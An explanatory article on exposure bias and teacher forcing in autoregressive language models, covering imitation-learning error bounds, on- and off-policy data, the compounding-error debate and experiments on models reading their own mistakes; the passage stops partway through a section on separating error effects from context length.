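# Exposure bias and whether offline data predicts a deployed language model's own failures

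## What do teacher forcing, exposure bias and offline data mean?

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how developers train a language model and how the model later produces text. During training, the model predicts each next word of a text that somebody else wrote. In use, it continues text it has written itself, including any mistakes. The term also covers any loss of quality that the mismatch causes. Researchers coined it in 2015 while working on translation, summaries and image captions. A similar mismatch arises whenever engineers build a test, a safety classifier or a collection of known failures from text the deployed model didn't write, and then use it to predict how that model will fail.

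### One sentence, two prefixes

An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on all the tokens before it. The text in front of the model at any step is its prefix. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, the chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole into one factor per token:

$$p_\theta(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

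Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model is answering a prompt, the prompt joins the prefix in every factor. Maximum-likelihood training looks for the $\theta$ that gives reference text the highest probability, where reference text means text that developers treat as correct, whether people or another model wrote it. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the loss that training minimises. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it this way:

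$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model gives the five words of "I took a long walk", a sentence from the same paper, the invented probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.4. Their product is 0.0002, and the loss is about 8.5. The word "long" contributes 3.0 of that because the model gave it the lowest probability.

Suppose that after "I took a", the model gives "walk" the highest probability. In training, the loss penalises the low probability of "long", but the next prefix is still "I took a long" because it is copied from the reference sentence. In generation there is no reference sentence, so the word the model chooses becomes part of the prefix for every later word.

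| Token to predict | Prefix in training | Prefix in generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | I took a | I took a |
| 5th | I took a long | I took a walk |
| 6th | I took a long walk | I took a walk yesterday |

Note that "I took a walk yesterday" is perfectly good English. The two columns differ even though the model has made no mistake.

### Where the terms come from

Teacher forcing means feeding the model the reference token in place of its own output. The name comes from Williams and Zipser's 1989 paper, *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. Williams and Zipser defined teacher forcing as replacing a unit's actual output with the "teacher signal" in later computation, wherever such a signal exists. They wrote that the technique was already in frequent use, so they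 probably named it rather than invented it.

Language modelling has a more basic reason to use teacher forcing. Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation* that reference prefixes follow directly from combining maximum likelihood with the chain rule. Every factor in the formula above conditions on the true earlier tokens, never on the model's own. There is also a practical reason, which is that a network produces nearly random tokens early in training, so its own output is a poor prefix to learn from. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained an image-captioning network that always received its own previous token. It scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, against 28.8 for ordinary teacher forcing.

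Bengio and colleagues described the mismatch without calling it exposure bias. They worried that one wrong token could put the network into a state it had never met in training, where it would make further errors. They proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy. At each training step, the network receives either the reference token or its own, chosen at random, and the probability of receiving the reference token falls as training goes on.

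Later the same year, Ranzato and colleagues introduced the name "exposure bias", because the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution" and never to its own predictions. They credited the idea of training on a model's own predictions to 2009 work by Daumé and colleagues, so the concern is older than neural text generators. They also objected that scheduled sampling changes the prefix but not the targets. In their example, the network has so far written "I took a walk", but the fifth target is still "walk", so training pushes the network towards writing the word twice.

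Papers on large language models still use the term "exposure bias". *GRAFT* (2026), which covers models that plan sequences of tool calls, uses it for the difference between the reference prefixes a model sees in fine-tuning and the prefixes it generates itself in deployment.

### A certain mismatch and a disputed harm

Anyone can confirm the difference in prefixes by reading the training code. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, attributes exposure bias to how the model is trained, not to the model itself. Whether the difference in prefixes makes the output worse is an empirical question. In principle it might not, because a model that had learned the distribution of reference text exactly would generate prefixes with that same distribution.

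Schmidt similarly argues that, given enough capacity, a model trained with teacher forcing can match its training distribution, so the underlying issue is how well the model generalises to prefixes that were not in its training text. On this view, teacher forcing is the cause, if there is one, and exposure bias is the symptom. Schmidt objects to people using the two terms interchangeably.

Scheduled sampling improves captions, but the results of Bengio and colleagues don't quite show that the mismatch was hurting them. Scheduled sampling raised the score on CIDEr, another caption measure, from 89.5 to 92.1. A variant that inserted tokens drawn uniformly at random, instead of tokens the network had chosen, reached 90.9. So on this measure, more than half of the gain appeared without training the network on its own mistakes. On BLEU-4 the random variant recovered less, 0.4 of 1.8 points. In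 a second experiment, on turning sentences into parse trees, Bengio and colleagues said they could not tell whether the improvement came from reducing the mismatch or from less overfitting to a small training set.

The same ambiguity appears in *Professor Forcing*, which introduced a method that pushes a network to behave alike in training and in generation, and reported that it acts as a regulariser, meaning it curbs overfitting. Schmidt concluded from the literature up to 2019 that nobody had separated exposure bias from ordinary gains in test likelihood, and that explicit attempts to find an effect had found nothing significant. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) still described an active debate with published work on both sides, though their own measurements suggested that errors accumulate as a text grows longer.

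### On-policy, off-policy and offline data

Terms such as "offline data" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy, and each action is its choice of the next token.

Data is on-policy when the relevant text came from the model being trained, monitored or tested. It is off-policy when the text came from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, counts expert demonstrations, a teacher model's outputs and replayed traces from earlier policies as off-policy. Teacher forcing on human text is therefore off-policy training, and so is the usual form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes exposure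 bias as a known weakness of this usual form. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own reasoning and the teacher gives feedback on each token.

Offline data is data that someone collected and fixed before observing the deployed model. An online dataset instead keeps growing through new interaction. The survey treats this distinction separately from on-policy versus off-policy, which is about where the text came from.

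Offline data can be either on-policy or off-policy. Suppose a company has its assistant answer 10,000 questions, stores the answers in a file, and uses them to build a classifier meant to catch the same assistant's mistakes after release. The file is offline because nothing will be added to it, and on-policy because the assistant wrote every answer. If the company then fine-tunes the assistant, the file becomes off-policy for the new version, even though its contents haven't changed.

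In practice, being on-policy is a matter of degree, because even fresh data can be somewhat off-policy. In current reinforcement learning for language models, one program (the inference engine) samples the responses and another (the trainer) computes the updates. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the resulting mismatch to small numerical differences between the programs and to stale weights, which occur when the engine is still running a slightly older model. The numerical difference stays roughly constant, but the staleness can grow because the bias it leaves enters the next update, which widens the lag. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) concludes that such training is effectively off-policy, even though the standard methods assume it is on-policy.

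*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a detail that matters well beyond training. The usual correction weights each sampled token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for it:

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is the prefix. This corrects the distribution of the next token given that prefix. It does nothing about how often the prefix itself comes up. The omission can be costly: Li and colleagues, who worked with two small Qwen3 models, report training collapses that survive per-token corrections and that do not show up in a divergence measured on the sampler's own prefixes.

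### One stored chat, three differences

The gap between next tokens and prefixes also exists in whole conversations, which add a further difference. For example, a shop with a 30-day return policy might have a stored transcript in which a customer asks its chat assistant how long she has to return a purchase, and the assistant wrongly answers 60 days. She then asks whether she can return a coat she bought six weeks ago. The assistant says yes, and a reviewer marks that last reply as a failure. The shop has since switched to a new model and wants to know what it can learn from the transcript about the new model's failures.

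Write $x$ for the opening prompt, $h$ for everything between that prompt and the reply under review, and $r$ for the reply. The chain rule applies here just as it does to tokens:

$$P(x,h,r) = P(x)\,P(h \mid x)\,P(r \mid x,h)$$

Each factor can differ between the stored chats and deployment.

- The prompts, $P(x)$. Perhaps the transcript dates from January, when half the customers were returning presents. In June they ask about delivery times. No model wrote these messages, so the difference is a plain distribution shift.
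- The earlier turns, $P(h \mid x)$. The old model wrote "60 days". The new one might have answered correctly, and then the customer would hardly have asked about a six-week-old coat, at least not in those words. Her second message is human text, but it depends on what the old model told her.
- The reply under review, $P(r \mid x,h)$. Given exactly the same conversation so far, the new model might notice the slip and correct it, or it might say yes as well.

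Within a single reply the same thing happens on a smaller scale, with the reply's earlier tokens playing the part of the earlier turns.

The term "on-policy" therefore needs a qualifier when it describes a conversation, because the new model may have written only part of it. If the shop keeps the stored prefix and has the new model write the next reply, which is called resampling, that reply is on-policy, but the old model still wrote the false "60 days" above it.

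### Which replies, which direction, how often

"Predicting failures" can mean deciding whether a given output is a failure, forecasting whether failures will become more or less common, or forecasting how often they will occur. Data that is good enough for one of these may be useless for another. Let $f(x,h,r)$ equal 1 if a reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate in deployment is then

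$$R = \sum_{x,h,r} P(x)\,P(h \mid x)\,P(r \mid x,h)\,f(x,h,r)$$

A classifier that judges single outputs estimates only $f$. Suppose a team builds one from 1,000 stored replies, half of them failures because the team went looking for failures. The classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good replies. If those percentages hold after release and one live reply in 1,000 is a failure, then out of 100,000 replies it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 4,995 good replies, so fewer than one in fifty flagged replies is a real failure. The classifier still separates bad replies from good ones as well as before, but the 50% share of failures in the stored set reflects how the team collected it and does not estimate $R$.

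To forecast a direction, a developer needs only the sign of the difference between $R$ for the old model and $R$ for the new one. If the old model fails on 40% of a fixed set of hard prompts and the new one fails on 20%, the developer has some reason to expect fewer failures after release, even if neither figure is close to the live rate. That expectation could still be wrong if the developer trained the new model against those same prompts, or if the new model has picked up faults that the prompts don't test.

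The failure rate is the hardest thing to predict because it depends on every factor in the sum. The stored chats need to resemble deployment in their prompts, earlier turns and replies, or someone needs to know how much each differs and reweight the data to correct for it. Errors in the three can also cancel, so a single forecast that matches the live rate is weak evidence that the stored chats were representative.

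## Why might errors accumulate when a model reads its own output?

Robotics engineers encountered this problem before anyone named it in text generation. In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Recordings of a good driver contain almost no moments when the car is half off the road. If a car that learned from them drifts a little, it reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to steer wrongly again and drift further. A language model reading its own mistakes might be in the same position, and much of the theory of exposure bias applies this argument to tokens.

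### Teacher forcing as behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats each recorded moment as a separate prediction of what the expert did. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is the same procedure. In teacher forcing, each situation is a prefix, and the only effect of choosing a token is to add it to the prefix. The expert is the distribution the reference text came from.

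Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage from compounding errors that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in a form that is easy to apply. Let $e$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Let the task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

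$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

Along the expert's path, the learner departs $Te$ times on average, so the chance that it departs at all is at most $Te$. Its training gives no guarantee about what it does after a departure, so it could incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The expected extra loss is therefore at most $Te \times T = T^2e$. If departures had no effect on later steps, it would be at most $Te$.

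Arora and colleagues apply both figures to text, placing a language model's extra loss between $Te$ and $T^2e$. Their argument is less rigorous than the original theorem. They define $e$ as the average divergence between the reference distribution and the model's distribution for the next token, and they assume it is at least as large as the rate at which the model's token differs from the reference token. This can't be literally true for text with several good continuations, because a perfect model has a divergence of zero but will often sample a different word from the one in the reference. The lower figure also assumes that self-written prefixes are never easier for the model than reference ones, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

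### A hundred tokens with an error rate of 1%

When $T = 100$ and $e = 0.01$, the worst-case bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong tokens, which is uninformative because there are only 100 tokens. If errors don't make later errors more likely, the expected number is 1. Where a model falls between these figures depends on how an error affects the tokens after it.

Suppose that an error can never be undone, so every token after the first wrong one is also wrong. Token $t$ is right only if the model has avoided an error $t$ times in a row, which has probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of wrong tokens is

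$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 100 - \frac{0.99\,(1-0.99^{100})}{0.01} \approx 100 - 62.8 = 37.2$$

Now suppose instead that after a wrong token the next one is right with probability 0.5. Write $w_t$ for the probability that token $t$ is wrong, with $w_0 = 0$. A token can be wrong because the model slips after a right one or because it fails to recover after a wrong one:

$$w_t = 0.01\,(1-w_{t-1}) + 0.5\,w_{t-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_t = \frac{0.01}{0.51}\left(1-0.49^t\right)$$

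Adding these up over 100 tokens gives $1.96 - 0.02 = 1.94$. The model slips about once, and an average slip lasts two tokens.

The same calculation works for any chance of recovery:

| Chance that the token after a wrong one is right | Expected wrong tokens in 100 | Expected wrong tokens in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 901 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 476 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.99 (errors have no knock-on effect) | 1 | 10 |

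The row for 0.01 matches a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite as proof that the growth can be quadratic. In that example, one slip makes the output wrong, and it stays wrong until a second slip corrects it. The quadratic growth appears while $Te$ is small. With no recovery, 10 tokens contain 0.53 wrong ones on average and 20 contain 1.97, nearly four times as many. The growth later flattens because the number of wrong tokens can't exceed the number of tokens.

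All five rows describe models with the same error rate on reference prefixes, so they would all get the same score on a test that uses reference text, although one gets 37 tokens wrong and another gets 2. Such a test measures $e$ but gives almost no information about recovery, because a model can only recover from an error and the prefixes have none (apart from slips that the human writers made and then corrected). Real text doesn't divide this neatly into right and wrong tokens, and the chance of recovery surely varies with the kind of mistake. Still, predicting the quality of long outputs from $e$ alone requires an assumption about recovery.

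### Training on the learner's own states

An obvious remedy is to let the learner practise recovering from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The partly trained learner then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on these examples and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwritten word recognition, and it beat the earlier methods in both games.

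The theory behind DAgger needs a measure of how much a single mistake costs. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $e'$ be the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uTe'$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost is of order $Te'$. If the mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies DAgger has produced meets this bound to within a constant. Here $e'$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a bounded, strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum)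 and unlimited samples in each round.

The change from $T^2$ to $T$ does not by itself mean fewer errors, because the linear bound uses $e'$, the model's error rate on its own prefixes, instead of $e$. For the model that never recovers, $e$ is 0.01 but $e'$ is 0.37. With a cost of 1 per wrong token and $u = 1$, the linear bound is 100 × 0.37 = 37 errors, which is correct but still high. DAgger helps only if the extra training lowers $e'$.

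Training a model to recover from its own errors requires an expert who can act well in the situations those errors create. In driving, the expert can steer back towards the road. For text, the expert has to write a good continuation of a flawed passage, which is harder than copying the next word from a reference. Scheduled sampling omits this step because its targets still come from the reference text.

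### Must accuracy fall as (1 − e)ⁿ?

A blunter version of the worry has reached a much wider audience. LeCun (2024), one of the pioneers of deep learning, put it on a slide at Harvard as "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed." The arithmetic comes from his slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes. Here $e$ is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

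$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The 37% matches the 37 wrong tokens in the example only because the numbers chosen give $Te = 1$. LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ smaller, but held that only a non-autoregressive model would remove the problem.

The slide includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats the assumptions as empirical questions, at least for systems in which a separate checker guides the language model. He proposes testing whether an error model that allows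 recovery fits the data better than $(1-e)^n$ does.

The assumption that errors are irreversible matters most. In the example with $T = 100$, the probability that every token is right is 37% with or without recovery, since recovery can't erase a slip. But the probability that the last token is right is 37% for the model that never recovers and 98% for the one that recovers half the time. With recovery, it is still 98% after 1,000 tokens. So the formula suits tasks in which one wrong token makes the whole output wrong, such as copying out a password, but not tasks in which the model can correct a slip and still reach the right conclusion.

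One could defend the formula by counting a token as an error only if no correct answer is reachable from it. LeCun's definition of $e$ suggests this reading. Errors are then irreversible by definition, but $e$ is no longer the error rate on reference text. Writing "I took a walk" where the reference has "I took a long walk" departs from the reference but doesn't count as an error, and neither does a false step that the model could still retract. The new $e$ might be far smaller than the old one, and it can't be calculated from test loss.

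On this reading independence turns out to be unnecessary too. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the answer goes irretrievably wrong at token $t$, given that it was still sound before. The chain rule gives an exact expression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

The probability that an answer is correct falls exponentially with its length if the error probability $e_t$ at each token stays above some fixed level, but $e_t$ need not stay above one. Suppose the correctness of a 100-token answer depends on only five tokens (such as a name, a date or a minus sign), each with $e_t = 0.01$. The answer is correct about 95% of the time, and so is a 1,000-token answer that depends on the same five tokens.

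Errors can also cluster by question. A model might never err on half its questions and err at a rate of 0.02 per token on the other half. Its average error rate on the first token is still 0.01, but 57% of its 100-token answers are correct instead of 37%. That share never drops below half, however long the answers get.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that generated text may well drift away from the training distribution, but that this doesn't necessarily make it incoherent or false.

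The argument shows only that a system with a steady chance of ruining its work at every step will fail at long enough tasks. That is also true of people and of any machine that works in steps, so it is no special reason to blame autoregression.

### When length drops out

Schmidt, who treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise, also questions the accumulation explanation. He suggests that researchers judge this failure by a standard other than likelihood, usually without stating it. Suppose a model writes three sentences that appear in no test set, two of them good and one malformed. Test likelihood penalises the model equally for all three, so a researcher who calls only the malformed one a failure must be using another standard. On this view, when remedies such as scheduled sampling work, they do so by regularising the model towards that standard. Schmidt also notes that a translation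 system depends less on its earlier output because it still has the source sentence as input. The source sentence gives the system something to return to after an error.

Schmidt's proposition doesn't include a rate, so it doesn't show how much data a model needs to generalise as texts get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) answer this question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for models trained with the log loss, the usual loss for language models.

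Their starting point is that minimising the summed token losses is maximum likelihood over whole sequences, so standard results apply to it. Let $M$ be the number of candidate models and $n$ the number of independently sampled reference sequences. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\text{learned},\text{true}) \le \frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The length $T$ doesn't appear. Foster and colleagues then show that if the expert is deterministic, meaning that each prefix has exactly one right next token, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

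$$\frac{8B\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

where $B$ is the most that a whole sequence can earn.

The proof avoids the quadratic penalty by bounding the chance that a sequence contains any departure from the expert, instead of adding up departures token by token. Until the first departure, learner and expert have written the same prefix. The chance that the learner departs somewhere in its own run therefore equals the chance that it would depart somewhere along the expert's, which we can measure on reference sequences. For example, with a million candidate models, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 reference sequences guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, whether the sequences are 100 tokens long or 100,000. Real networks correspond to vastly more than a million candidates, so the independence from length is more informative here than the figure of 14,000.

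The theorem is consistent with the recovery table because the two hold different quantities fixed. The table keeps $e$ at 0.01 however long the text gets. The theorem fixes the number of training sequences, so longer sequences give the learner more tokens to learn from. If slips are independent, a model that departs in only 1% of its sequences must have an $e$ of about 0.0001 for 100 tokens and 0.00001 for 1,000. Foster and colleagues in effect show when training can make $e$ fall with length in this way.

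The result rests on several conditions:

- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly, which theorists call realizability, and training must find the best-scoring candidate.
- The model must use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each position, $\ln M$ grows with $T$ and the penalty for length comes back.
- The total reward must not grow with length. If every token can earn up to 1, then $B = T$ and the shortfall is linear in $T$, which is still better than quadratic.

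Human text also breaks the assumption that there is a single right next token. For an expert who chooses at random among several continuations, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, with a shortfall that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. This guarantee still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is fixed. If every token earns its own reward, the number of sequences the learner needs may grow with $T^2$. No method avoids this in general, even one that can consult the expert during training.

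DAgger's advantage therefore looks smaller. Foster and colleagues prove that when realizability holds and positions share parameters, no interactive method improves on log-loss behaviour cloning for every class of models. Interaction can still help in particular cases. In one admittedly contrived example, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a bad first move is easy to repair, so a learner that can practise the repair needs far fewer demonstrations.

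Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that length didn't inflate them, the learner's shortfall did not grow noticeably as episodes got longer. It did grow with length in a toy language task, where a transformer had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex network to represent them. That explanation is plausible, but this task is also the closest to writing text.

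### When the model cannot represent the data

Realizability is the condition most open to doubt. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop it and ask what happens under misspecification, when no candidate model matches the true distribution. Let $b$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the truth and the best candidate. They construct cases where next-token training with log loss picks a model whose distance from the truth is at least

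$$c\,\min(1,\,bT)$$

for some constant $c$, however much data there is. If the best candidate has $b = 0.0001$ and the text is 1,000 tokens long, training can end up with a model about a thousand times further from the truth, up to that constant. A good model exists, and the log loss passes it over.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the damage has a ceiling. They assume that the true probability of a token is never more than $W$ times the probability any candidate gives it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance is at most of order

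$$\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\ln W\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{T\ln W}{\delta}\,b$$

More data shrinks the first two terms but not the third. So the amplification is linear in $T$, up to the other factors. Without the assumption about $W$, there may be no limit, because a model has infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a token that occurs.

The reference text contains enough information to avoid the factor of $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a method that compares candidate models by the probabilities they give to whole sequences. The chosen model's distance from the true distribution is at most a constant multiple of $b$, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. The method needs neither realizability nor a bound on $W$, but it is impractical because it has to compare every candidate with its strongest rival.

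Rohatgi and colleagues then show that any method built on a sum of per-token losses can incur the factor of $T$, even with unlimited data. The theorem covers models with separate parameters at each position, which transformers don't have, and in the example that proves it $b$ is only $2^{-T}$. For 100 tokens that is less than $10^{-30}$, which would still be negligible if multiplied by 100. They point out this weakness and leave a stronger example as an open problem. For a simple class of models with fixed features, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

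The answer also depends on how one measures misspecification. Both papers note that if the best candidate is close to the truth in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure than Hellinger distance, the log loss again gives a guarantee that does not depend on $T$. This is a strong condition, because chi-squared divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is tiny.

Nobody can check which case applies to human writing, because nobody has the true probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect misspecification when a model of limited capacity learns from the whole internet, and when a weaker student learns from a powerful teacher. In distillation, however, the teacher's token probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that mixing these into the student's loss removes the need for a bound on $W$, although the factor of $T$ remains.

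## Do language models get worse after reading their own mistakes?

Tests on reference text can't show whether a model recovers from a wrong token, so researchers have to let the model write and see what it does next. Early experiments, on models that are tiny by current standards, reached opposite conclusions. Newer experiments agree more, and they show that many models make more mistakes when earlier mistakes are in their context. The effect depends on the kind of mistake and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

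### The early dispute

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the premise by swapping prefixes. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles with ordinary teacher forcing. They then gave it prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, either from real articles or from its own output, and had it write the next 20 tokens. Their measure is a ratio:

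$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score of continuations of reference prefixes}}{\text{score of continuations of self-generated prefixes}}$$

If reading its own text harmed the model, the ratio would be above 1, and if errors accumulated, it would rise as the prefix got longer. With BLEU and four other scores, the ratios were all between 0.998 and 1.008 and hardly rose with prefix length. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated continuations of reference prefixes 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality than continuations of the model's own text, and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for how well they fitted the prefix.

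Scores like BLEU compare large batches of text, so they could miss a continuation that reads well but has nothing to do with its prefix. He et al. therefore also measured the distance between the model's distribution for the next token and the true one. Nobody knows the true distribution of Wikipedia, so they treated one trained model's distribution as the true one and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's distribution was at most 2.7% further from the true one after its own prefixes than after reference prefixes.

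They did find harm when they damaged the prefixes on purpose. Shuffling the words of a reference prefix increased the distance by almost 90%, but the harm shrank as the model kept writing. They called this self-recovery, and the published version, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), suggested that it counteracts exposure bias.

Arora and colleagues measured accumulated error instead. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts up to a length of 512 tokens. As the authority on what should come next, they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Let $R(l)$ be the total divergence between the two models over the first $l$ tokens, measured on GPT-2's own prefixes, and let $e$ be the average divergence per token on reference prefixes. Without accumulation $R(l)$ would equal $le$, so the excess is

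$$\frac{R(l) - le}{le}$$

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues described the growth of accumulated error as near-quadratic. They also argued that perplexity, the standard test score for language models, does not measure this accumulation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on reference text. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with $e$ but at only 0.40 with $R(l)/l$. Log perplexity is $e$ plus a constant, so the first correlation had to be high and only the second is informative.

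These results conflict less than they seem to, because the curve can be near-quadratic in shape and still be low. Under the worst-case bound from imitation learning, the excess at 512 tokens would be 51,100%. Arora and colleagues report about 70% at most, and 39% for plain sampling, the method He and colleagues used. If the 39% was measured at 512 tokens and the excess grew in proportion to length, it was only about 5% at 60 tokens. He and colleagues mostly stopped at 60, with a few runs up to 100, so they tested lengths at which the effect is small.

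BLEU is higher when a model's phrases also occur in real text, while the divergence rises sharply when GPT-2 gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the authority. But the authority is itself a language model trained by teacher forcing, so its probabilities are least reliable after strange prefixes, which are the ones that matter here. The stand-in writer used by He and colleagues gives correct probabilities by construction, but only for artificial text. They also acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would easily pass the test based on their ratios.

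### Decoding and repetitive loops

The way a model picks its tokens matters at least as much as length. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A higher temperature makes the draw more random, while top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely tokens. Arora and colleagues give these figures for GPT-2:

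| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

(Greedy decoding is above 70%, according to a figure caption in the same paper.) Arora and colleagues attribute the differences in quality to error accumulation because $e$ is the same in every row. But the model and its training are also the same in every row, so one could equally attribute the differences to decoding.

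Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, studied the most visible of these failures, in which a model repeats a phrase endlessly. GPT-2 did this in about 93% of greedy outputs and fewer than 1% of sampled ones. The writing had usually gone wrong before the loop began. Chiang and Chen compared 50 generated passages with the real text, up to just before the repeated phrase first appeared, and could pick out the generated one 78% of the time.

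Chiang and Chen also tested what keeps a loop going. They pasted a sentence after an article excerpt once, twice or three times, and measured how closely GPT-2's next words copied it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sentences taken from GPT-2's own loops, the overlap rose from 0.45 to 0.68 to 0.89. For the opening sentences of real articles, it rose from 0.15 to 0.33 to 0.49. So repeating a sentence makes further repetition more likely even if a person wrote the sentence and it has nothing wrong with it. The loops therefore look more like GPT-2 continuing a pattern than failing on unfamiliar text. Chiang and Chen conclude only that exposure bias is probably part of the cause.

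### Separating errors from length

The leading explanation for the clearest effect in larger models is also that they continue a pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and reports only the new total.

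For example, if "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct running totals are 88, 57 and −7. Suppose the model wrongly writes 47 after "coach". Then −17 after "doubt" counts as correct, because Sinha and colleagues check each update against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying an old one forward.

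All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet for Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Measured turn by turn, accuracy did fall during the run.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it filled up with errors. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history at that turn is equally long whatever the share of errors, so any difference in accuracy comes from the errors. If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 comes from length.

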